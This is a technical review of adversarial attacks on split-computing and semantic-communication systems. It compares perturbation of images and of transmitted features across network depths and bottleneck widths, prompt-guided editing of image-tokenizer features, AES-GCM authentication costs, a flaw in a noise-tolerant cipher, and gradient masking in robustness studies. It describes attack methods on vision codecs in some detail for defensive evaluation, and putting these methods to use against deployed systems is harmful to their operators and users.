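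| ε | Accuracy, pictures attacked, % | Accuracy, features attacked, % | Estimate, pictures attacked | Estimate, features attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.68 | 98.89 | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| 0.05 | 78.64 | 88.63 | 2.11 | 2.16 |
| 0.07 | 31.59 | 67.98 | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| 0.10 | 1.22 | 20.58 | 1.51 | 1.81 |

The estimates and the accuracy fall together, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for the measure. In the attack on pictures, however, the estimate fell by only a third as ε grew from 0.01 to 0.10, while the accuracy fell from 98.68% to 1.22%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The features still carried a good deal of information about the digit, and the tail was using it to give wrong answers.

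The five estimators also give very different values. With ten digits, I(Y;Z) can't exceed about 3.3 bits, or 2.3 in natural-logarithm units. Two of the estimators, designed to give upper bounds, stayed above this limit in either unit throughout. One ranged from 8.61 to 9.88 and the other from 5.08 to 27.88, so neither narrows down the true value.

A modest difference in scale between pixels and features would account for the whole gap in accuracy. Attacks on pictures with ε = 0.05 left 78.64% accuracy, and attacks on features with ε = 0.06 left 79.96%. Likewise, ε = 0.07 on pictures left 31.59%, and ε = 0.09 on features left 34.75%. The feature attacker therefore needed an ε about 1.2 to 1.3 times as large for a similar effect. The network's layers contain batch normalisation, which sets the typical size of their outputs regardless of the pixels' scale, so a 1.3-fold difference in scale would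 be unremarkable.

### Attack success by depth

The main experiments used 1,000 validation photographs from ImageNet-1K, the thousand-class version of ImageNet. The network classified all of them correctly before the attack. The six architectures were three standard classifiers (VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152), each with and without a bottleneck. All three classifiers have five blocks of convolutional layers, and the split normally came after the third block.

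The white-box attacks all use gradients. Three of the black-box attacks use the scores the tail assigns to each class, and the other three use only the final label. All six rely on repeated queries, which an attacker altering live traffic may be unable to send.

On ResNet152 with a bottleneck and ε = 0.01, all ten attacks succeeded more often on the pictures than on the features. The success rate on pictures was 57.49% higher on average, though the paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. A comparison across all six architectures, using three of the attacks and ε = 0.003, gave an average difference of 58.33%.

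To test the effect of depth, Zhang and colleagues attacked the output of the first, third and last blocks in networks without bottlenecks. They used PGD and Square Attack, a black-box random search. These are the success rates, in per cent, at the smallest and largest budgets for PGD and at the largest for Square Attack:

| Network | Attack | ε | Picture | First block | Third block | Last block |
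|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PGD | 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG16 | PGD | 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| VGG16 | Square | 0.015 | 98.8 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| ResNet152 | PGD | 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet152 | PGD | 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |
| ResNet152 | Square | 0.015 | 94.7 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 0.7 |

Attacks succeed less often on features from deeper blocks, as the corollary predicts. But for the first and third blocks, most of this protection disappears with a slightly larger perturbation budget. On ResNet152 at ε = 0.015, PGD succeeded on 99.4% of the images and 98.5% of the features from the third block. For pixels under the l∞ norm, this budget still only allows each value to change by slightly less than 4 steps out of 255.

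A change of units could also easily produce differences as large as those at the smallest budget. If the third block's features were multiplied by five, an l∞ attack with ε = 0.015 would be equivalent to one with ε = 0.003 on the original features. The reported success rate on ResNet152 would then fall from 98.5% to 43.1%, even though the network and the attacker were the same.

A factor of five isn't enough to explain the last block. PGD succeeded on 7.3% of those features at ε = 0.015, but on 88.1% of the pictures with a fifth of that budget. The likely reason is that very little of the network remains to magnify the change. After its last block, ResNet152 only averages each channel over the picture and applies a single linear layer. An attacker who may change each value by ε can then shift the gap between the scores of classes y and k by at most

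ε · Σⱼ |w(y,j) − w(k,j)|,

where w(y,j) is the weight that connects channel j to class y. In a tail this simple, the gradient points almost directly to the best perturbation, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the low success rate. VGG16 has three fully connected layers after its last block, which would fit its higher rate of 35.2%, although a difference in the scale of the features could also produce that.

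Strong resistance therefore appears only at the last block, where the device, as with a deep bottleneck, might as well compute the label and send that instead. At depths shallow enough for a small device to compute, a white-box attacker with ε = 0.015 succeeded at least 93.5% of the time.

These results are not a reason for an operator to send pictures instead. A white-box attacker on an unprotected link could alter the picture with a success rate of 88.1% or 98.8% at the smallest budget tested. Systems that send features inherit this weakness. Sending features may reduce it at a given ε, but not enough to rely on.

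### How narrow should the bottleneck be?

The study's other theorem concerns compression. It gives the information left after an attack as

I(Y;Z*) = I°(Y;Z) − O(|Z||Y| / √n).

Here I° is the information an ideal version of the features would carry. The second term is a penalty that grows with the number of possible feature values |Z| and the number of classes |Y|, and shrinks as the number of examples n rises. On this account, a narrower bottleneck reduces the penalty, but a very narrow one also lowers I° because the features no longer hold what the tail needs.

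The penalty comes from Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, who were studying a different problem. They asked how far an estimate of mutual information from a random sample can be from the truth. For features with finitely many values and a sample of size m, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no larger than

(3|Z| + 2) · log m · √log(4/δ) / √(2m),

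plus a smaller term. There is no attacker in this result. It puts a ceiling on bad luck in sampling, and the actual error could be anywhere from zero up to that ceiling. Zhang and colleagues reason that an attacker wants to reduce performance, so the information must approach the bottom of the permitted range, and they replace the inequality with an equality. But an attacker's inputs aren't a random sample. They could do more damage than the bound allows for, or much less.

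The bound is also too loose to predict anything at this scale. |Z| counts the distinct values a message can take rather than its channels, so even three 8-bit numbers give a |Z| of about 16.8 million. With the roughly 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet-1K, the expression above comes to more than 400,000. The quantity it bounds can't exceed about 7 in the same units, because there are only a thousand classes. The theorem is still useful as a rule of thumb that simpler messages give an attacker less to exploit, as long as they aren't too simple for the task.

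The experiments on width loosely fit the rule of thumb. The original ResNet152 was 78.31% accurate. Adding a 12-channel bottleneck reduced this to 77.47%, and a 3-channel one to 70.01%. Zhang and colleagues attacked the features of all three networks with four methods, using perturbation budgets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03. The attacks succeeded less often on the 12-channel network than on the original. Narrowing the bottleneck to 3 channels did not lower success rates further, and in most cases raised them.

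The exception was MIM, a gradient attack with momentum, at the largest budget. It succeeded on 79.5% of samples with 12 channels and 75.0% with 3. Zhang and colleagues treated this 4.5-point drop as noise, but it is larger than the 2–3% variation they report between devices and random seeds.

The gain from the original network to the 12-channel one is hard to attribute to the number of channels alone, because inserting a bottleneck also adds layers, requires new training and changes the scale of the features. The comparison between 12 and 3 channels is cleaner, and in its l2 results the 3-channel bottleneck performs worse than it appears to. Because ε is a mean over t values, the attacker may move the features a total distance of √(εt). Going from 12 channels to 3 leaves a quarter of the values, which halves that distance for a given ε, yet the attacks were no less successful.

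The width at which accuracy begins to suffer varies between systems. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context*, list the accuracy of a split ResNet-50 for six widths:

| Channels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 60.79 | 72.59 | 73.59 | 75.5 | 75.70 | 75.5 |

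Esposito and colleagues' network lost about 1.9 points of accuracy when it went from 12 channels to 3, compared with 7.46 for ResNet152 in the other study. Its accuracy fell steeply only with a single channel. If the extra vulnerability at 3 channels comes from lost accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues believe, this network might be able to use 3 channels safely, so 3 channels is not a reliable general design threshold.

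### Compression and gradient masking

Zhang and colleagues also compared six ways of compressing the features. Three use bottlenecks trained in different ways: one on labels, one to imitate a larger network, and one with both methods in stages. Two keep the network's architecture unchanged and compress the output, one with JPEG-style coding and the other with plain rounding. The sixth, Entropic Student, combines a bottleneck with rounding and entropy coding, so it is the closest to the learned codecs that a real system would probably use.

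For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues left out gradient attacks because several of the methods can cause gradient masking. They used Square Attack and Triangle Attack, a black-box method that needs only the final label, with a larger ε of 0.05. For the methods with a bottleneck, attacks on pictures had higher success rates than attacks on features, by 79.07% for Square Attack and 87.22% for Triangle Attack. For JPEG-style coding and rounding without a bottleneck, the differences were 55.8% for Square Attack and 0.25% for Triangle Attack. Triangle Attack therefore worked about as well on features as on pictures when there was no bottleneck, which casts doubt on a general rule that features are more robust.

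Dropping attacks that might fail because of gradient masking is sensible, but it leaves the comparison without a strong attack. Square and Triangle had two of the three lowest success rates on features in the earlier test. On the third block of ResNet152 at ε = 0.015, Square succeeded on 21.9% of samples and PGD on 98.5%. Using only Square there would have missed most of the images that could be successfully perturbed, and the tests on compressed features could have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues claim only robustness to attacks that search in fewer dimensions, which the evidence supports. A stronger test would run PGD with a smooth approximation of the rounding.

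Several studies found that classifiers trained with an information bottleneck resisted altered pictures well, in some cases better than networks trained on attacked examples. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) repeated the evaluation with a varied set of white-box l∞ attacks. It found that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that gradient masking had probably inflated the earlier results. Those attacks changed pictures, so the findings don't refute claims about robustness to altered features. They do make it unwise to assume that Entropic Student or any similar codec is robust until it has been tested with an adapted gradient attack.

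The results for the uncompressed networks in the depth experiment are more reliable because they show none of the usual signs of gradient masking. PGD beat Square Attack at every depth and budget, and attack success rates rose with ε in almost every case.

### Depth under other limits

Setting the budget according to the scale of the features could show whether deeper features still look safer. Kumari and colleagues had tried one way of doing this four years before the first version of the split-computing study. They attacked a network's input, measured how far each hidden layer moved, and set that layer's budget in proportion to the average movement. Rescaling a layer by c then multiplies its budget by c, so a change of units can no longer make the layer look safer.

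With these budgets the order reversed, and hidden layers were easier to attack than the input on five image datasets. Robustness generally declined with depth, then recovered somewhat in the last layers. Some of the disagreement comes from how the networks were trained. Kumari and colleagues studied networks trained on attacked images, which particularly strengthens them against attacks on the input, whereas the split-computing study used networks with ordinary training.

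The budget probably accounts for more. If an attacker may move the features as far as an input attack would, the movement that the input attack caused is one of the permitted changes, so a competent attacker on the features can hardly do worse. Neither this budget nor an equal ε is a neutral way to compare a picture with its features. Equal ε ignores how much the head magnifies a change to the picture, while matching the movement gives the feature attacker the benefit of that magnification and a free choice of direction.

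An experiment in the same paper suggests how much it matters that an attacker can change the features in any direction. Kumari and colleagues computed a damaging change at a hidden layer, then searched for a small change to the picture that would produce it. On MNIST this attack reduced accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks were practically equal, at 47.46% and 47.41%. Kumari and colleagues could exploit little of the hidden-layer weakness through the picture, but an attacker on the link can change the features directly.

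Nobody appears to have rerun the ImageNet experiments with limits on the change that scale with the features, although Zhang and colleagues released their code. One could divide the smallest successful change by the typical distance between the features of two photographs. Because this ratio stays the same when every feature grows by the same factor, it would show whether the third block really is more robust than the first.

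Furutanpey and colleagues also apply the data-processing inequality to network depth, but they argue that a deep bottleneck filters out changes made to the image. Those changes pass through every layer before the bottleneck. Their results can't serve as a replication, because a change made on the link skips those layers and passes through only the tail.

A more recent result on altered features points the other way from the ImageNet experiments. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, consider an attacker who doesn't know the network or where it divides and can only intercept features. The attacker collects a large number of them and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the features to a short code and rebuilds them. To attack a message with code a, the attacker picks a target code b, mixes the two as

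(1 − ν)a + νb,

and sends the features that the decoder builds from the mixture. The strength ν runs from 0 to 1.

This attack was much more successful at deep split points than at shallow ones on AlexNet and VGG19, two older image classifiers. Yousefi and Debroy suggest that deep features have a more meaningful structure, which helps the autoencoder produce convincing fakes that the tail misclassifies with high confidence. On a third network, MobileNet, the attack succeeded easily at every split point they tried.

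These results are compatible with PGD's failure on the last block of ResNet152. The strength ν sets how far the features move towards a target, but does not limit how much any one feature may change. Features near the output differ greatly between classes, so a small change seldom moves one picture's features into another class. An attacker who can send the other class's features instead does not need to rely on small changes.

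## Replacing features outright, and authenticating them

An attacker who can overwrite the whole message has no perturbation budget, but still has to decide what to send. Almost any features will produce a label if that is all the receiver computes, but random features won't produce a convincing picture if the receiver rebuilds one that somebody may look at. Xi and Zhu, in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*, added noise to the features of learned image codecs, and the decoders returned blurred, distorted or noisy pictures that a viewer would easily recognise as damaged.

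The decoder learned to rebuild pictures from the features of real photographs, which are a tiny fraction of the messages the format can express. In a real photograph, the features of neighbouring regions fit together because edges and textures, such as fur or brickwork, continue from one region to the next. Independent random changes destroy that fit, and the decoder never learned to produce a sensible picture from the result.

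Features from a different photograph are as consistent with one another as the original ones were. The easiest way to get them is to run the public encoder on that photograph, which achieves no more than swapping one JPEG file for another. Xi and Zhu add two methods for editing the intercepted features directly to match a text prompt.

### Editing with a prompt

Xi and Zhu expect all devices to share one standardised codec, so their attacker on the link also has the encoder and decoder.

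Their first method uses a latent diffusion model, a network that generates features by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker starts by mixing the intercepted features z with random noise ε:

z_T = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε.

The number ᾱ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the original remains. At 0.25, for example, the original has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. The model then removes the noise, guided at every step by a numerical encoding of a prompt such as "a photo of a tiger". Because the model was trained on genuine features, it should produce features that the decoder turns into a clean picture. Xi and Zhu do not report how much noise they added, so it is unclear how much of the sender's scene remains.

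The other method needs no generative model. The attacker decodes the intercepted features into a picture and compares the picture with the prompt using CLIP, a public pair of networks that convert pictures and text into vectors. A picture and a caption that match have vectors pointing in similar directions. The attacker computes

L(z) = 1 − cos(CLIP picture vector of g(z), CLIP text vector of the prompt),

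where g is the shared decoder, and then repeatedly adjusts the features:

z ← z − η∇L(z).

The step size η is small, and no network weights change. The method uses gradients in the same way as the norm-bounded attacks on features, but it steers the decoded picture towards a chosen subject and sets no fixed limit on the total change.

Xi and Zhu tested image tokenizers, which turn a picture into a list of tokens. In a typical tokenizer, each token is a whole number that points to an entry in a codebook shared by sender and receiver. The gradient step in this second method produces fractional values, so the attacker would have to round them to codebook entries before sending them. The paper does not describe this rounding, which could undo part of the edit.

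### Are the edits hard to detect?

Xi and Zhu used four tokenizers (VQGAN, TiTok, One-D-Piece and IBQ) on 256-by-256-pixel pictures. They modelled the link as digital and error-free, so that any change in the output had to come from the attack. Their results are example pictures. For the diffusion method, they show edits towards six prompts, including a tiger, a ship and a green apple. For the gradient method, they show edits towards dogs and a tiger on each tokenizer.

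The examples show that someone with these powers can make a decoder output a plausible picture of something else. They give little evidence of how often this works, because Xi and Zhu don't report a success rate or how many pictures they tried. They also mention a setting in which the receiver predicts labels, but report no results for it.

The claim that the edits are hard to detect has even less support. Xi and Zhu write that the edited features keep their natural statistics and would be hard to catch with simple distributional tests, but they report neither the statistics nor a test. The claim is plausible for the diffusion method, because the model learned to produce features of this kind. It is less plausible for the gradient method, because L rewards only a match with the prompt and has no term that keeps the features typical. A fair test would train a detector on genuine and edited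 features, report its false alarms, and then let the attacker adapt to it.

Even a good detector of this kind could miss the simpler attack, in which the attacker runs the real encoder on another real photograph. The resulting message has no unusual statistics to detect, so only its context, such as previous frames from the same camera, could reveal the swap.

*Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026) describes the same danger for satellite images, where people assessing a disaster or an insurance claim may be unable to tell an observed object from an invented one. One remedy it suggests is to send the features with a compact digest of statistics that the rebuilt picture should satisfy. This might catch a decoder that invents details after a bad transmission, but it would not stop an attacker who can rewrite the features, because they could also rewrite an unprotected digest.

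### Authenticated encryption

Xi and Zhu call for lightweight cryptographic protection as future work, but existing cryptography already works on the error-free digital link in their experiments. In *Secure Digital Semantic Communications*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a semantic system that sends discrete bits can use conventional authenticated encryption, so the receiver rejects manipulated features instead of decoding them.

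The usual choice is AES-GCM, which *COD-ssi* (2026) notes is widely used in TLS 1.3 and IPsec, two protocols that protect internet traffic. The sender first compresses the features to a bit string M and then computes

(C, T) = Enc(K, N, M, A).

K is a secret key that sender and receiver share, and N is a nonce, a number the sender uses only once with that key. C is the encrypted message and T is a 16-byte tag. A is associated data, which is not encrypted, but the tag authenticates it along with the message. The receiver checks the tag before decrypting, and if the check fails, no features reach the decoder.

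Without the key, an attacker learns nothing from the ciphertext C except its length and has a negligible chance of producing a new message with a valid tag. These guarantees require a different nonce for each message. If the sender reuses one, an attacker can learn how the two messages differ and may be able to forge others.

The associated data should include the sender's identity, the task, and the versions of the encoder and codebook. Otherwise an attacker could deliver a valid message from one stream to another, where a different codebook would give the message's numbers a different meaning. Developers do omit this data. A security review in *Ember* (2026), a paper on an encrypted messaging system, found that the app passed none to AES-GCM.

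Encryption alone doesn't prevent replay, because a recorded message still has a valid tag when an attacker sends it again. The sender therefore puts a sequence number in the associated data, and the receiver refuses any number it has already accepted or that is too old. Chen and colleagues recommend this for control messages as well as features. Sequence numbers may not catch a message that the attacker blocked and delivers late, because the receiver hasn't seen it before, so a car or robot also needs a timestamp and a limit on message age. The sequence number can also serve as the nonce, provided the device never restarts the count under the same key, for instance after losing power.

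### What the tag costs

AES-GCM normally adds 28 bytes to a message, 12 for the nonce and 16 for the tag. The payload sizes below come from the bit rates measured by Zhang, Abdi and colleagues and Furutanpey and colleagues.

| Message | Payload, bytes | Increase, one picture per tag | Increase, ten pictures per tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photograph, learned entropy model | 9,620 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
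| ImageNet64 picture, shallow bottleneck | 649 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 picture, shallow bottleneck | 73 | 39% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet64 picture, deep bottleneck | 5.9 | 476% | 48% |

Protecting the features adds little overhead in the systems people are most likely to build, but the overhead becomes large when the message is only a few bytes. A deep bottleneck sends about 6 bytes, and protecting them adds 28 more, nearly five times the size of the message. The relative increase is smaller on a real network because the IPv4 and UDP headers already take 28 bytes, so the whole packet grows from about 34 bytes to 62.

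Batching several messages under one tag reduces the overhead but adds delay. At 30 frames per second, a batch of ten delays the earliest frame by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres. A batch of a hundred reduces the deep bottleneck's overhead to 4.8% but delays the earliest frame by 3.3 seconds. That may be fine for counting animals at a feeding station, but it is too long for braking. Combining features that a device computes at the same moment, for example from several cameras, avoids this delay.

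A device can also save bytes without batching. If both sides derive the nonce from the sequence number, as in TLS 1.3, the sender need not transmit it, although the receiver must still know which number to expect. A shorter tag saves more but makes guessing easier. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) uses a 64-bit tag from HMAC, another standard authentication method, and allows at most 2²⁴ verification attempts per key. A forger who guesses at random then has a total chance of about

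2²⁴ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁴⁰,

or one in a trillion. The limit has a drawback for a live camera feed. An attacker sending 30 forgeries a second would use up the attempts in six and a half days, and the two sides would need a new key before then.

If one authentication tag covers a message that spans several packets, the receiver cannot verify any of it until every packet arrives, so the system loses the tolerance to missing packets that Okada and Nishio worked to achieve. Giving each packet its own nonce and tag avoids this if the receiver can decode the packets separately. For a 9.62-kilobyte message in seven packets, the nonces and tags would add 196 bytes, or about 2%.

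Yousefi and Debroy argue that conventional security is burdensome for small devices, but their examples are fully homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation. Those methods let machines compute on data that stays hidden from them, which is far more demanding than checking whether a message has changed. AES-GCM, which can do that check, is efficient, and many processors have hardware support for it. Managing the keys is harder, since every device needs one and someone has to replace those that leak.

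### When every symbol arrives with noise

Authentication codes require the receiver to get exactly the bits the sender protected. In DeepJSCC, noise changes every honest message, so a tag computed over the transmitted symbols would fail even without an attacker. In *Multi-hop Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with Deep Hash Distillation*, Bergström, Gündüz and Günlü (2025) therefore call traditional cryptographic authentication infeasible for such distorted data.

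Ordinary encryption has a related problem because it deliberately removes the similarity that DeepJSCC relies on to cope with a bad channel. In DeepJSCC, similar pictures produce similar symbols, so a little noise does only a little damage. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with systems that keep compression and transmission separate, which can use conventional encryption and authentication.

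Designers can restore exact bits by giving up some of the analogue behaviour. *From Semantic to Token Communication* (2026) describes digital versions of DeepJSCC, including one that compresses the features with a learned model of their probabilities and then applies an error-correcting code. Once the code has removed all the errors, an ordinary authentication tag works. Such a system probably loses some of DeepJSCC's ability to degrade gradually as the channel worsens, since a tag either passes or fails.

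**Encryption that tolerates noise.** *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Transmission with Visual Protection* (2021) trains one network to disguise the picture before the encoder and another to restore it afterwards. Tung and Gündüz (2022), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel and Encryption Coding*, instead built on learning with errors, a mathematical problem that underlies several modern ciphers. Their sender rounds each feature to one of 16 levels, adds a mask modulo 4093 and transmits the result. After decryption, the receiver has

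z′ = z̄ + e + n (mod 4093),

where z̄ is the rounded features, e is a small error from the cipher and n is the channel noise. The noise simply adds to the features, and the decoder learns to tolerate it.

An attacker's changes to the encrypted values add to the features in the same way. The 16 levels are about 256 apart, so an attacker without the key can shift a feature by about one level by adding 256 to its encrypted value. An attacker who can guess the original features, perhaps because a fixed camera always films the same wall, could turn them into any others. Tung and Gündüz claim that their scheme provides secrecy but do not claim that it protects integrity.

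The scheme is also not secure as described. The mask depends only on the public key and some random numbers, and the paper says the seed for those numbers can be public. Anyone with the key and the seed can calculate the mask and subtract it with one line of algebra. The paper's test did not reveal this attack because it relied on a neural network trained to eavesdrop on CIFAR-10 pictures, whose reconstructions were no better than a picture of average pixel values. To be secure, the scheme would need a secret seed and fresh random numbers for every message.

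**Security from the radio channel.** Physical-layer security uses properties of the radio link, and most such work on semantic systems is about secrecy. *Physical Layer Security for Digital Semantic Communication* (2026) adjusts transmission power and adds artificial noise to keep chosen bits from an eavesdropper. *Intelligent Wiretap Code Design* (2026) combines discrete features with a randomised code, and *DeepGuard* (2025) alters the preamble of a DeepJSCC transmission. All three address eavesdropping, but keeping a message secret does not stop someone from changing it. *SecDiff* (2025) also finds that most secure DeepJSCC methods focus on encryption or eavesdropping.

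In physical-layer authentication, as Liu and colleagues describe it, a device first proves its identity with ordinary cryptography, and the receiver records a profile of its signal based on traits such as small hardware imperfections or how the signal travels through the room. The receiver then accepts later transmissions if they match the profile closely enough. Requiring a closer match catches more attackers but also rejects more legitimate transmissions. A profile based on how the signal travels can go out of date when the device or anything around it moves. A detailed simulation of the surroundings could also help an attacker imitate the profile.

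*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes a scheme that lets the receiver authenticate the sender before recovering the message. The scheme adds a tag to the pilot signals, which are known symbols that help the receiver measure the channel. Because the receiver can check this tag without the message, the tag cannot show whether the message has changed.

Semantic authentication would accept a picture if its content is right, even if its pixels differ. Bergström and colleagues take a step towards this by training DeepJSCC to preserve a picture's deep hash as well as its pixels. The deep hash is a 64-bit fingerprint computed by a neural network, which gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. A sender could protect the fingerprint with an ordinary authentication tag, and the receiver could compare it with the fingerprint of the rebuilt picture. Bergström and colleagues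 did not test this against an attacker, and they point out that deep hashes are not cryptographic hashes.

The difference matters because a semantic check has to accept some mismatch. If the receiver allows 8 of the 64 bits to differ, a random fingerprint would pass about once in 3.6 billion tries, but an attacker does not have to try pictures at random. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly queries a hash function and adjusts a picture until its fingerprint approaches a chosen target. An attacker could use this method to make a false picture match the true picture's fingerprint.

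*SignDeepSC* (Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen, 2026) uses a protected summary to repair messages rather than reject them. The system transmits text and sends a short "semantic signature" over a separate channel, which takes 3.3% more bandwidth. This signature is a learned vector, not a cryptographic signature. The paper measures the output with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences match the original. Under a PGD attack on the main channel, the system scored 0.238. The score fell to 0.050 when the attacker could also make small changes to the signature.

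Even the better score is low compared with the 0.778 the system reached without an attack. Another of their tables lists 0.537 under what appears to be the same PGD attack and 0.375 under the one-step FGSM. The one-step attack did more damage, which suggests gradient masking, and Alhaj and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible concern. The protection also depends on keeping the signature from the attacker, and they suggest encryption or frequency hopping to do this.

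### What a valid tag cannot prove

A valid tag proves that someone with the key produced the message, but not that the message is true. If an attacker alters the scene a device is sensing, the device will still authenticate the resulting features, and an attacker who controls the device can authenticate anything. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe encryption and authentication as necessary but insufficient, because attackers can also exploit the learned model or corrupt its training data.

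Encryption also doesn't hide features from a hacked or dishonest server, which has to decrypt them before use. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) points out that TLS protects features only in transit. An attacker on the link can still block messages, and Chen and colleagues warn that in some semantic systems a few important packets largely determine the result.

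A dishonest car in a collaborative perception group has a valid key, and if the whole group shares one key, that car can also send messages in another car's name. Digital signatures prevent this because each car signs with its own private key, but common elliptic-curve signatures take 64 bytes, four times the size of an AES-GCM tag. Signatures also let the group trace false features to the car that signed them, but only after the false features have been detected by other means.

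## Altered images that pass through the bottleneck

Authentication can't stop an attacker who alters the picture before the device encodes it. Compression might help, because an encoder that keeps only the information needed for the task might discard the attacker's perturbation along with other unneeded detail.

Furutanpey and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 study, first posted in December 2024. Their bottlenecks seemed to prevent most of the damage, and deep bottlenecks did somewhat better than shallow ones. But some of their attacks may have failed for reasons that a determined attacker could get around, and other researchers have broken learned codecs that looked just as robust.

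### Why a shallow bottleneck should filter less

Furutanpey and colleagues expect shallow bottlenecks to filter out less of a perturbation for the same two reasons that shallow encoders send more bits. They have fewer layers to separate useful information from the rest, and they have to serve tasks that their designers may not know yet. They therefore keep more detail, which an attacker can exploit.

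A perturbation only works if it changes something the network uses, but both reasons depend on it being redundant. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* gives a small example in which each input is two numbers. The first number's sign always gives the correct label, and the number can be as large as 10. The second number's sign is right 90% of the time, and the number is never larger than 1. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the first sign, which takes one bit. The trained bottleneck also relied on the second number, and shifting that number by 1 was enough to fool it.

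### Results with and without a bottleneck

Furutanpey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet64. They trained three versions of each network, one with no bottleneck, one with a shallow bottleneck and one with a deep bottleneck. They attacked each model separately using torchattacks, a public library of standard attacks.

The four attacks were FGSM, Carlini–Wagner, the elastic-net attack (EAD) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). EAD searches for a small alteration that leaves most pixels unchanged. JSMA finds the pixels that most affect the output and changes them strongly. It needed too much memory for ImageNet64, so the tests on that dataset used a version that picks one pixel at a time.

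These are some of the falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Network | Attack | No bottleneck | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | FGSM | 74.6 | 48.7 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | EAD | 85.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Carlini–Wagner | 87.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | JSMA | 87.6 | 20.8 | 17.6 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | FGSM | 66.2 | 40.5 | 42.9 |
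| SVHN | ResNet-101 | Carlini–Wagner | 92.2 | 17.3 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet64 | ResNet-101 | FGSM | 38.4 | 24.1 | 21.0 |
| ImageNet64 | ResNet-101 | JSMA | 36.7 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

The shallow bottleneck lost less accuracy than the baseline in all 36 combinations of dataset, network and attack. The deep bottleneck lost less than the shallow one in 35 of them, and the exception was FGSM on SVHN with ResNet-101.

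Furutanpey and colleagues also conclude that the gap between shallow and deep bottlenecks widens for more complex tasks, but this depends on how the gap is measured. Averaged over all networks and attacks, it was 3.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4.6 on SVHN and 3.8 on ImageNet64. But the ImageNet64 networks were only 49.36% accurate to begin with. As a share of original accuracy, the gap was 4.2% on CIFAR-10, 4.9% on SVHN and 7.6% on ImageNet64.

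Some of the numbers look like mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the reported average drop in the baseline networks' accuracy under Carlini–Wagner is 87.8 points, but the accuracy listed for that dataset is only 85.25%. Under EAD on the same dataset, accuracy drops by exactly 7.8592 points for two of the three networks with deep bottlenecks and by 8.8592 for the third. Errors like these wouldn't explain a difference of 80 points between networks with and without a bottleneck, but they make it hard to trust a difference of one or two points between shallow and deep bottlenecks.

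The Carlini–Wagner results on CIFAR-10 are also hard to reconcile with the theory that discarding information stops the attack. The shallow bottleneck sends 18 times as many bits as the deep one, so it should have let much more of the attack through. But accuracy fell by similar amounts, 7.8 points with one and 6.8 with the other. This suggests that the protection comes from something both bottlenecks share, such as rounding or added noise.

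### Signs of gradient masking

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, all three iterative attacks did more damage than one-step FGSM when there was no bottleneck. With either bottleneck, FGSM did the most damage on every dataset and network. This reversal can be a sign of gradient masking when the attacks have equal budgets, but these did not. Furutanpey and colleagues found that FGSM altered nearly every pixel and made considerably larger total changes, measured by the l2 norm, than Carlini–Wagner or EAD, which are both designed to find small changes.

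The size of the changes to an image can't fully explain the damage they do, because JSMA made larger changes than FGSM in the l2 norm but did less damage in most cases. Furutanpey and colleagues infer that bottlenecks resist strong changes to a few pixels better than faint changes to many.

Rounding is another possible explanation. The codec rounds a feature value of 2.3 to 2. An attack that raises the value to 2.45 has no effect, while one that raises it to 2.6 changes the transmitted integer to 3. An attack that seeks the smallest possible change could easily stop too soon if it used a smooth approximation of the codec and the final test used real rounding. Random noise in the bottleneck could also undo a change that barely crosses the boundary between two classes. In either case, the attacker could compensate by making a slightly larger change, and Carlini–Wagner has a setting for this.

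This explanation fails if the attack used the real, noiseless codec throughout, because the search would have continued after changes that didn't work. Carlini–Wagner and EAD have no fixed limit on the size of their changes, so with useful gradients and good settings they should eventually fool almost any network. In that case, a loss of only 7.8 points would suggest masking or poor settings. Furutanpey and colleagues don't report the attack settings, the ε for FGSM or how gradients passed through the rounding step, and they don't describe adapting any of these attacks to the codec.

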